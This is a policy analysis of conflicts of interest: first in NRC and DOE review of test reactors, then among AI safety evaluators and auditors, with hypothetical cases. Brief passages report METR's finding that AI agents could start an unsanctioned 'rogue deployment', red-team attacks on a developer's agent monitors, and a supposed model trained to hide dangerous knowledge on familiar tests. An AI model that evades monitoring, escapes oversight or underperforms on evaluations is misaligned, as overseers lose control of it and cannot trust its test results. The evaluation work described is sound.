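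The heat transfer coefficient measures how easily heat leaves the wall. The air is at 50°C, the wall has an area of 100 square meters, and the vessel must stay below 650°C. Northbank's code uses a coefficient of 40 watts per square meter per degree, but the true value is 32. The code's value is too high because its developers fitted their formula to tests on old, oxidized steel, which radiates heat better than Northbank's new vessel will.

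| | Heat (megawatts) | Coefficient | Vessel temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northbank's calculation | 2.00 | 40 | 550°C |
| NRC's own input model, same code | 2.08 | 40 | 570°C |
| NRC's own input model, different code | 2.08 | 34 | 662°C |
| The real reactor | 2.00 | 32 | 675°C |

The NRC's staff carefully build their own input model and assume 4 percent more heat than Northbank does. With the shared code, they get a temperature only 20 degrees above the company's and still 80 degrees below the limit. The two results are close, but both are more than 100 degrees too low. A different code, with a formula that is also slightly wrong, would have shown the vessel over the limit and prompted questions.

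So a separate input model is only a partial safeguard. It can reveal that a company entered the wrong wall thickness, but not that the equations both sides use contain an error. Comparing the code with experiments can find such an error if the experiments resemble the real reactor. Another test on oxidized steel would have confirmed Northbank's formula without revealing the mistake.

NRC staff could also vary the coefficient to see how much the result depends on it. With Northbank's own figure for heat, any value below about 33 puts the vessel over the limit, so staff would know to check the coefficient. This takes little extra computing, but someone has to suspect that the formula matters.

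Nobody in this example has tried to help Northbank. A shared error can persist even if no reviewer has a conflict of interest. Still, the laboratory's interests could make the error last longer, because reporting it might upset the companies that use the code and set back the reactors DOE is funding.

### How DOE approves a test reactor

Measurements from working reactors would help expose errors like this one, and DOE plans to provide some. The Atomic Energy Act requires a "person" to have an NRC license for a reactor but excludes DOE and its contractors from that term, as Ponangi and Lutz explain. DOE can therefore authorize a reactor for research under its own rules. In Executive Order 14301 of May 2025, President Trump told DOE to speed up these authorizations so that test reactors could operate within two years of a substantially complete application. He also set a goal of approving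 at least three reactors by July 4, 2026. In August 2025, DOE chose 11 projects from ten companies for its Reactor Pilot Program.

Groom (2025), in *Expectations for NRC Staff Involvement with Prospective NRC License Applicants*, a memo from the acting head of the NRC's reactor licensing office, describes how DOE's approval works:

- The company and DOE agree on safety requirements and on the engineering standards the company will follow.
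- DOE reviews a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half complete.
- DOE reviews a final safety analysis of the reactor as the company has built it.
- A team checks that the equipment, procedures and staff are ready.
- The company starts the reactor in stages and must pass DOE-approved tests before moving on.

As written, this is a serious review, but not one against the NRC's requirements. The DOE (2025) standard that sets out these steps exempts facilities that the NRC regulates. DOE has also been changing its rules. National Public Radio reported that DOE had secretly rewritten the safety and security directives it uses to approve the pilot reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, responding in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), said DOE had cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies'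 discretion.

The laboratories help with the reviews. DOE and NRC's *Addendum No. 9 to the Memorandum of Understanding* makes DOE responsible for drawing on their expertise, as appropriate, to "minimize the time required to enable construction and operation" of privately funded reactors. DOE will also help the companies understand and navigate the regulatory process. The technical contact for the reviews is the manager of DOE's Idaho Operations Office, which oversees Idaho National Laboratory.

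The laboratories also host some test reactors. Idaho National Laboratory has been preparing facilities called DOME and LOTUS for experimental reactors, and its Virtual Test Bed includes models of candidates for them. A laboratory could supply the code, the test facility and some of the reviewers for a reactor tested at its own site. The pilot program, by contrast, is for sites outside the national laboratories, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Advanced Nuclear Technology Update* (2025). One company, Valar Atomics, has a test reactor at a state-owned energy center in Utah.

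### The October 2025 addendum

DOE's approval of a test reactor matters much more to the NRC if the company later seeks a commercial license. Another of the May 2025 orders, number 14300, told the NRC to create a faster route to a license for designs that DOE or the military had tested and shown to work safely. The addendum carries this out for DOE's reactors and fuel facilities. An NRC office head signed it on October 2, 2025, and a DOE deputy assistant secretary on October 24. It modifies a 2019 memorandum on nuclear innovation, and the agencies posted it on November 3, according to Nuclear News' *NRC, DOE update MOU* (2025).

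Its key provision commits the NRC to an expedited pathway for reactors that DOE has authorized and tested. The NRC is to focus its review on problems it finds while licensing the new reactor, such as any caused by design changes, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed in the DOE review". A matching provision covers fuel facilities.

The addendum doesn't define "addressed", which could mean that DOE considered a risk, that DOE found it acceptable by its own standards, or that DOE's finding would also satisfy the NRC. Suppose DOE accepts Northbank's estimate of how fast the salt corrodes the vessel and lets the company run a small test reactor for two years. Northbank then applies to the NRC for a commercial reactor that will run for 40 years. The longer life is clearly a new risk, but since the corrosion estimate isn't new, NRC staff might treat it as already addressed,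 even though a small error in the yearly rate would add up to 20 times as much over 40 years as over two.

The addendum also lets the NRC lend employees to DOE to help with DOE's reviews. DOE will give the NRC feedback on their performance, and the employees must follow a procedure from DOE's Idaho office for technical disagreements they can't resolve. The addendum has no rule against an employee helping DOE approve a reactor and later reviewing the same design for the NRC, which would mean judging their own work.

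### What the NRC did in 2026

The NRC announced Groom's memo in January. Under the memo, NRC staff may watch parts of a DOE review if the company invites them, but they have no part in the decision. The company specifies what the staff will observe and what feedback it wants, and the NRC bills the company for their time. The staff may tell DOE whether they think the design is adequate.

Groom also wrote that contracting requirements prevent DOE from sharing information from these reviews with the NRC unless the company agrees. The addendum, however, says DOE will share all the information the NRC needs to use the reviews in licensing. The NRC can ask for more once the company applies for a license, but until then its observers will probably see mostly what the company agrees to share.

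In April the NRC (2026) proposed a rule to create the faster route, which would also cover reactors approved by the Defense Department (also called the Department of War). The agency expected that it would not need to repeat technical reviews that addressed the same issues as the license application. It received 136 comments and finished the rule in October, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement.

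The final rule is more cautious than the proposal about relying on DOE approval. The NRC already requires companies with new kinds of reactors to show that the safety features work, either through analysis, testing and experience or by testing a prototype. For the first route, there must also be enough data to assess the computer codes the company uses over a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions. The proposal would have made a tested, DOE-approved design a third way to meet this requirement. Under the final rule, a company can use information from DOE's approval as evidence but must explain how it satisfies the NRC's regulations, including the existing testing requirement.

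| Document | What it means for the NRC's review |
| --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14300, May 2025 | The NRC should look "solely" at risks from the new application and not revisit those DOE has addressed |
| Addendum, October 2025 | The NRC should focus on risks from design changes "among other things" and not revisit those DOE has addressed |
| Proposed rule, April 2026 | A tested, DOE-approved design would be a third way to meet the testing requirement |
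| Final rule, October 2026 | Information from DOE's approval can help a company show that it meets the testing requirement |

The NRC softened its description of the executive order. In April it wrote that the order "requires" a faster route and that reviews "shall" focus only on new risks. By October it was writing that the order "contemplates" the route and that reviews "should" have that focus. The order itself had not changed, so the NRC may have wanted more room to re-examine DOE's findings.

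How much discretion NRC staff use will depend partly on the guidance. Under a draft, they were to "leverage prior DOE or DOW authorizations" in ten areas of their review, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance*. The final version, which took effect on November 23, is voluntary for companies and covers selected basic areas rather than every NRC requirement, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

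### The dispute over DOE's findings

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the addendum amounted to "relegating the NRC to a subservient position to the Department of Energy". *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025) reported that some former regulators also warned that the plan could endanger public health. In January, after the report about DOE's directives, Lyman argued that the changes made an independent NRC more important. If DOE has weakened its standards, the NRC would be skipping a second review of risks that DOE examined less thoroughly than before.

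Beyond Nuclear (2026) and 12 other groups objected to the proposed rule on legal grounds. They argued that the NRC would be accepting another agency's safety findings without verifying them, and that "safe" in the proposed text was vaguer than the legal standard of adequate protection of public health and safety. They also questioned whether DOE could legally approve the pilot reactors. The 1974 Act requires the NRC to license most demonstration reactors operated to show that a design is suitable for commercial use, and DOE describes the pilot program as a way to "fast-track commercial licensing".

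DOE's position relies on the purpose stated in Executive Order 14301, which is to establish that the technology works, not that it is commercially suitable. Groom's memo describes the program both ways. The groups pointed out that earlier projects with DOE support, including TerraPower's plant in Wyoming and Kairos's Hermes reactors, all went through the NRC. This shows that the pilot program departs from recent practice, but it doesn't prove that it is illegal.

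The agencies reply that they are avoiding duplicated work and that the NRC still makes its own decision. In a January release (NRC, 2026), Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the agency would conduct "independent reviews" while using DOE's insights to "avoid duplicating efforts". An April release said the NRC's use of DOE's reviews would depend on how well a company showed that those reviews met the requirements for a license. The final rule is consistent with this position and addresses part of the groups' objection about verification.

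"Subservient" overstates the NRC's legal position, because the addendum preserves the agency's independence, creates no legal obligations, and lets either side leave with 30 days' notice. The practical risk is greater, because a reviewer who wants to reopen a question will have to justify the delay to managers whom the president has told not to revisit it, and will need the time and expertise to show that DOE was wrong. The groups cited a report that an official assigned to DOE had told the NRC's commissioners to expect to "rubber-stamp" reactors that DOE or the military had approved. The commissioners have rejected that idea.

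The argument about duplication is good for measurements. If DOE has recorded the temperature of Northbank's vessel with the pumps off, the NRC gains nothing by ordering the same test. Those measurements might also expose the mistake in the shared code. The argument is weaker for judgments, such as whether two years of corrosion data are enough to predict 40 years of wear. A second opinion is useful there because another group might reach a different answer.

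Some supporters of nuclear power make a similar distinction. The Breakthrough Institute's *Shared Data, Independent Review* supports better use of DOE's data but wants the NRC to preserve its independent safety review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Public Comment on NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized* (2026) asked the NRC to state that DOE's approval may inform the NRC's safety finding but can't replace it. It also wanted companies to identify gaps and differences in assumptions between the two agencies' reviews.

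The alliance proposed that the ACRS judge whether the NRC is right to rely on a DOE analysis, without evaluating DOE's conclusions itself. That would save time, but the committee might miss the problem in Northbank's case. It could find it reasonable to trust an experienced laboratory's heat transfer formula and never learn that the tests behind the formula used the wrong steel. The committee would do better to choose a few of the analyses that matter most to safety and examine them in full.

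### Why section 170A reaches so little of this

Section 170A applies only when a laboratory works for the NRC, so it leaves out much of the influence a laboratory can have through computer codes and DOE reviews.

| What happens | Does section 170A apply? |
| --- | --- |
| The NRC pays Idaho to run a confirmatory analysis with a code Idaho wrote | Yes |
| The NRC pays Idaho to adapt one of its codes | Yes, for that job |
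| NRC staff run a DOE code themselves | No, because nobody outside the NRC is doing the analysis |
| A laboratory helps DOE approve a reactor, and the company cites the approval to the NRC | Probably not, because the laboratory was working for DOE |
| An NRC employee helps with a DOE review | No, because the NRC is supplying the work |

Even where the law applies, it may not prevent errors that come from shared codes. Idaho might disclose that it wrote the code a company used, and the NRC might avoid the conflict of interest by sending the confirmatory analysis to another laboratory. If that laboratory ran the same code, an error in it could still affect both the company's analysis and the confirmatory one.

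Section 170A may not cover the addendum, because DOE does its evaluations for its own approvals and the addendum doesn't authorize the agencies to exchange money or services or to enter into a contract. The addendum also contains no conflict-of-interest provision. Someone could still argue that the law applies, because it extends to any "agreement, or other arrangement" for covered work and the NRC will be using DOE's evaluations. If a court agreed, the NRC could try to use the 2005 exception for DOE.

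This leaves a way around the NRC's screening. If the NRC asked Ridgeway, the invented laboratory whose engineers wrote Northbank's corrosion model, to judge that model, the NRC's procedures would require the agency to find another laboratory or approve a waiver. But DOE could ask Ridgeway to help review Northbank's test reactor, and Northbank could then cite DOE's approval in its license application. Ridgeway's opinion of its own model would reach the NRC without a disclosure form or a waiver. The addendum doesn't specifically require anyone to tell the NRC that Ridgeway took part. The NRC could ask any company that cites a DOE approval to name the laboratories that worked on the review and describe the work those laboratories had done for the company.

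## AI evaluators that work for both governments and developers

Governments that want AI models tested face much the same shortage of independent experts as the NRC. Most people who can tell whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack or deceive its users work for the companies that build such models, or for a few outside organizations that those companies also use. An AI evaluator is an organization that tests models for dangerous capabilities or behavior for a government, a developer or both. Demand for evaluators is likely to grow quickly, because six American companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

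### Who pays the evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does take money from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of its funders, and the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical help. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to an August 2026 notice in METR's *Updates*.

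OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access and free tokens (the units of text that developers normally sell), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an appeal for donations by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, lists free access among the organization's "conflicting incentives". At the time, METR would also accept donations from developers' employees, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone who works for a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models). Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, had already sold all her shares in it. METR's conflict policy commits it to mitigating conflicts where possible and to disclosing, in its reports on companies, any that remain.

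Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and works with both developers and government agencies. It thinks evaluators should charge for their work, and under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), clients generally pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, turns down separate grants and investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

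Two months after publishing those norms, Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It raised money from venture investors and set up a separate team to build tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies at the frontier of developing or using them. Apollo could therefore end up testing the models of a company that buys its software, and the published norms don't mention product sales. Its board offers some protection because Apollo reserved one of the three seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, who may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations.

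Irregular is an Israeli company that tests how people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks and fraud. Irregular (2025) reported annual revenue in the millions and $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it, according to Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* also mentions government clients. The UK government and Anthropic both use Irregular's framework for scoring how hard a hacking task is, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*.

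Some of Irregular's investors have ties to the companies it tests. Sequoia has invested in both Irregular and OpenAI, and a report that delayed an important OpenAI model could cost it more than it would ever earn from Irregular. Assaf Rappaport invested his own money in Irregular while he was chief executive of Wiz, a security company that Google had agreed to buy six months earlier. There is no sign that an investor has influenced a test, but a rule that covered only Irregular's own shareholdings would miss these ties.

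Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, sells protection for AI systems and runs contests in which the public attacks them. It ran one with the UK institute in 2025. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety committee the next month. Gray Swan's contests have targeted OpenAI's models, among others. Neither Gray Swan nor Irregular appears to have published a conflict policy comparable to METR's or Apollo's.

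### Who approves publication

METR used to have to submit some of its evaluation reports to companies for approval. It got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. They could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed but had no right to approve the report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to stop.

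METR made concessions to the companies to carry out the study. Any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it cut some interesting supporting details without a note. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced both the option to leave silently and how hard it resisted redactions. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR also left out some unflattering claims, which it described as neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

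METR has criticized a company that gives it access, evidently without losing that access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's sample size, framing and questions made it weak evidence. Five months later, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

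Secrecy can also hide who an evaluator's clients are. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that staff use to classify information, including facts about METR's funding and its relationships with developers. When METR tests an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it belongs to, and they discuss it by codename. Developers would probably share less without such rules. But a government official who asked METR about its current clients might get an incomplete answer, and some of METR's staff would not know enough to notice the omission.

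### The national laboratories' two roles in AI

DOE's laboratories also evaluate AI models, partly because they employ people with the clearances and knowledge to recognize a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons. In 2024 Anthropic began letting DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration test its models for such answers. That November, the Commerce Department's AI institute set up a task force on national security testing that included ten of the laboratories.

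The same laboratories are partners and customers of the developers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia. In July Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 of its staff. In August Anthropic announced that it had built a filter with DOE and the laboratories to flag worrying conversations about nuclear technology, and that it was already using it on Claude. In December DOE signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as part of a program to speed up science with AI.

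If the government asked one of these laboratories how well Claude's nuclear safeguards work, the laboratory might have to judge a filter it had helped build. As a customer, it might also play down a fault that would take a model it relies on for research out of service, or it might search harder for faults because its own secrets are at risk. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a test.

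The laboratories' ordinary rules on personal interests would not resolve the problem. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) covers employees' financial interests in the lab's private research partners, but not the lab's own stake in a partnership. DOE's contracting officer can also approve exceptions.

### The FrontierMath episode

The best-documented disclosure failure in AI evaluation concerns Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard problems written by dozens of mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, so a model could not have learned the answers from the internet. The first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the work.

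On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch revised the paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The connection drew wide attention only in January 2025, after someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about it either.

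Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. OpenAI also had a large share of the problems and solutions. It had promised verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check this. Epoch was still preparing a set of problems to hold back so that it could verify scores itself.

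Even a developer that kept this promise would have had an advantage over its rivals, because only it could study the problems to see which methods were worth developing. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. This doesn't prove cheating, because the released model was a different version, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. But most readers in December did not know they needed an independent score to compare with OpenAI's, and none was available to them.

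Epoch AI now discloses much more. Its *Funders* lists the FrontierMath contract and two further OpenAI projects from 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. It also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the UK government and the EU's AI Office. Epoch promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence.

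Epoch's disclosures are still incomplete. It gives dollar amounts for its large donations but not for its contracts, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from OpenAI. It may also omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which could give it a small stake in a client such as Google, but it doesn't name the companies.

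A technical barrier, unlike disclosure, might have kept the problems from OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google DeepMind and AVERI, an organization that promotes AI auditing, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. A developer can normally see the prompts an outsider sends to a model on its servers, and could use them to prepare for the next test. Google DeepMind's staff expect the protection to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

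### What the current rules require

| Rule | Is it binding? | What it requires | Does it define independence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal purchasing rules | Yes, for federal contracts | Officials must identify and deal with contractors' conflicts | No |
| UK procurement law | Yes, for most public contracts | Officials must identify and mitigate conflicts in the award | No |
| Illinois audit law | Yes, from 2028 | Developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other | Partly |
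| California and New York laws | Yes, but they require no audit | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors | No |
| White House accord | No | Each company hires an external auditor | No |

The federal government's main AI tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models for government testing led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. If CAISI hires an outside evaluator, the general federal rules on contractors' conflicts should apply, but CAISI has no equivalent of section 170A.

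Outsiders have also had trouble learning how the government's wider system for reviewing AI models works. On September 9, 2026, a group of advocates wrote to President Trump asking him to release the voluntary framework behind a June executive order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework was secret, the public couldn't check whether it limited which clients outside testers could have.

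UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant both to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. The institute has no shares to divest, but it may later have to judge a safeguard that it helped a company improve. British procurement law mainly addresses whether the people awarding a contract have an interest in who wins. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published contract terms that define when an evaluator is independent of a developer.

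Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have shown that it is competent, and the developer may not tie payment to the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor's report must address any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

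The ban on financial interests clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the ban covers an auditor that sells the developer monitoring software, gets free tokens from the developer or shares an investor with it. If the auditor left such a tie out of its report, the state might not find out. The developer has to publish only a summary and a redacted copy, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, according to DLA Piper (2026).

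The White House accord, which the six companies signed on September 29, 2026, takes effect sooner but requires less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met administration officials in early December and agreed on dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by January 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

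Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. A firm could help design a company's safety controls, then assess them within a narrow scope and issue a favorable report. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to face independent quality reviews. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also called for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that could gain business from stricter standards, but the claim that the accord lacks these definitions is easy to check and appears to be right.

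For now, AI companies can set their own tests of an evaluator's independence. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition and probably most of the second, although it relies on Anthropic for access. Anthropic has also chosen SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it may still benefit from Claude's sales. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

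### The case for working with developers, and the case against

The evaluators' best argument for working with developers is that it gives them access. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an outsider who waits for the release will find problems late. Apollo Research argues that meaningful testing requires evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October also found vulnerabilities, and neither exercise could have been done from outside the company.

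Evaluators used to have much less access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post from 2024, quotes METR as saying it had run only informal pilots with developers, in which it received some non-public access and computing credits but had no formal arrangements. Another post from that year, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, criticized developers for making little real use of outside testers. Evaluators can fairly claim that cooperation has since given them a much better view of the risks.

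The need for money is a weaker reason to work with developers, but still a reasonable one. Barnes explained that METR competes with AI companies for the same researchers, whose pay has risen steeply. Apollo expects demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. Fees from developers would help with both problems, and a company that profits from a model arguably ought to pay for testing it. But METR's $71 million shows that at least one evaluator can raise large sums elsewhere, though there may not be enough donors to support many more.

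Critics worry more about who can end the relationship than about bribery. A developer that dislikes an evaluator can hire another or stop sharing information, and an evaluator that loses access may have little to publish. METR's harsh review of Anthropic suggests that evaluators can resist this pressure, but Anthropic has publicly committed to independent assessment and would have been embarrassed to drop METR for criticizing it. Other developers may be less tolerant, and if one had used METR's silent exit option, the public would not know.

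Access can also lead readers to trust an evaluation too much. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An honest evaluator with full access may still miss a danger, and the developer can then cite the evaluation as reassurance.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's fees still needs the developer's permission to examine its systems. A legal right of access would reduce the evaluator's dependence more than refusing fees does. The Illinois law requires developers to give auditors the materials they need, so from 2028 a developer won't be able to end an audit by withholding them. The developer will still choose the auditor, though, and can choose a different one the following year.

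## Applying the nuclear conflict rules to AI evaluators

Under the NRC's rules, the government agency buying the advice would judge whether an evaluator is independent. A hypothetical case shows what the agency would probably decide. A government institute wants to pay Fernhill, a private evaluator, $500,000 to test whether a new AI model has dangerous biological knowledge. The model's developer, Oxbow, already pays Fernhill $5 million a year for similar tests. The institute has adopted the NRC acquisition regulation, which suits a private contractor like Fernhill better than the procedure for DOE laboratories does.

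### Disclosure and the two test questions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) counts any effort to appraise a technology, process, product or policy as evaluation, so its rules would cover testing AI models. The institute would have to change one term, because the NRC's main disclosure duties concern work for organizations the agency regulates, and an institute that only tests models doesn't regulate anyone. It could replace that term with "any developer whose models we test".

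With that change, Fernhill has to disclose the scope and dates of its work for Oxbow and a contact at the company. The institute should also ask the price, since it will matter later. If Fernhill's contract with Oxbow forbids disclosing the relationship, the institute can't make the finding that section 170A would require, so Fernhill doesn't get the job. Evaluators can avoid such contracts. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, for example, discloses in all its public reports whether it received funding for the assessment.

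The institute then asks whether Fernhill has conflicting roles that might bias its judgment. It clearly does, because finding a serious danger could delay Oxbow's release and lead Oxbow to drop Fernhill. Fernhill may also have told Oxbow a month earlier that the same model was safe, in which case it would be checking its own work.

The contract might also give Fernhill an unfair competitive advantage, because Fernhill would learn which questions the institute asks and which scores worry it, and could sell practice tests to developers. The institute could bar Fernhill from using this information in its private business, as the NRC does. But the NRC's other remedy, sharing data widely so that no company gets a head start, would backfire, because published questions could end up in a model's training data and some might help a person build a weapon.

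Oxbow could also benefit from learning the test questions, a danger the nuclear rules don't address. A steel vessel corrodes at the same rate whether or not its designer has seen the test plan, but a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test.

### Separate divisions, waiting periods and money

Fernhill offers to set up a government division with its own staff and manager. The institute would reject the offer because the NRC applies its conflict rules to a whole company.

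Fernhill could instead give up Oxbow as a client. Under a rule like the NRC's, it could not work for Oxbow during the institute's project or for a year afterward. If the project took six months, Fernhill would forgo $7.5 million from Oxbow to earn $500,000, so it would almost certainly refuse. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so Fernhill could also miss nine releases over those 18 months.

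The NRC's rules for companies are weaker on past work because they define a conflict by a contractor's present or planned interests. If Fernhill finished its last Oxbow test in June and bid for the institute's job in July, it could say it had no current conflict. The institute should copy the NRC's procedure for laboratories, which usually covers the previous five years.

Oxbow pays Fernhill $10 a year for every dollar the institute is offering. That falls between the 2 cents and $1,333 in the NRC's two examples. But in both examples, the work for the utility was unrelated to the work for the NRC, whereas Fernhill does nearly the same work for both clients. That overlap would normally disqualify Fernhill even if Oxbow paid much less.

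Auditors in other fields also look at how much of a firm's income comes from one client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report typical limits of 10 or 15 percent. Fernhill would need annual revenue of at least $50 million to keep Oxbow's share to 10 percent, or about $33 million for 15 percent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that such limits may be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator could meet a limit more easily if it also worked in other industries.

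### Another source, or a waiver

The institute would next look for a qualified evaluator with no tie to Oxbow. If it found one, it would hire that evaluator and have no reason to consider a waiver.

It should also check the replacement's ties to Oxbow's rivals, which might want a harsh report. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but the NRC's first test question is broad enough to cover the investment.

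Fernhill might propose to run the model while university biologists write the questions and judge the answers, but this probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the institute would still depend on Fernhill for an essential part of the test. Getting a model to show everything it can do takes skill and persistence, and an evaluator that gives up early will make the model look safer.

If the search failed, the institute could consider a waiver. It would have to show that the test was vital, that only an evaluator with a conflict could do it satisfactorily, and that contract terms or technical review could neutralize the conflict. The first condition is easy to meet for a test of biological weapons risk. The second needs evidence from a real search. For the third, the institute could:

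- have outside biologists approve the test plan before Fernhill begins;
- keep some questions secret from both Fernhill and Oxbow, and ask them itself;
- rerun a random sample of Fernhill's tests and try harder to draw out dangerous answers;
- read the full records and write the conclusion itself.

The secret questions would be especially useful. If the model showed more dangerous knowledge on them than on Fernhill's questions, Oxbow might have trained it to hide what it knew on the familiar ones, or Fernhill's questions might have been too easy.

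As at the NRC, the institute's top staff official would decide on the waiver, and the institute would publish the justification and approval. Fernhill would probably lose the job if anyone else could do it, and otherwise get a waiver for this test alone.

### How AI evaluation resembles nuclear research

Both fields have few experts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier models. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and evaluators often share those people's social circles and views about which risks matter. Engineers who work closely with a reactor vendor may likewise absorb its assumptions.

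The company being evaluated also holds much of the information the evaluator needs. SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters, to learn what a model could do if someone bypassed the filters. An evaluator that has already worked with such versions for a developer will find its next test easier, just as a laboratory's earlier projects help it win the next one.

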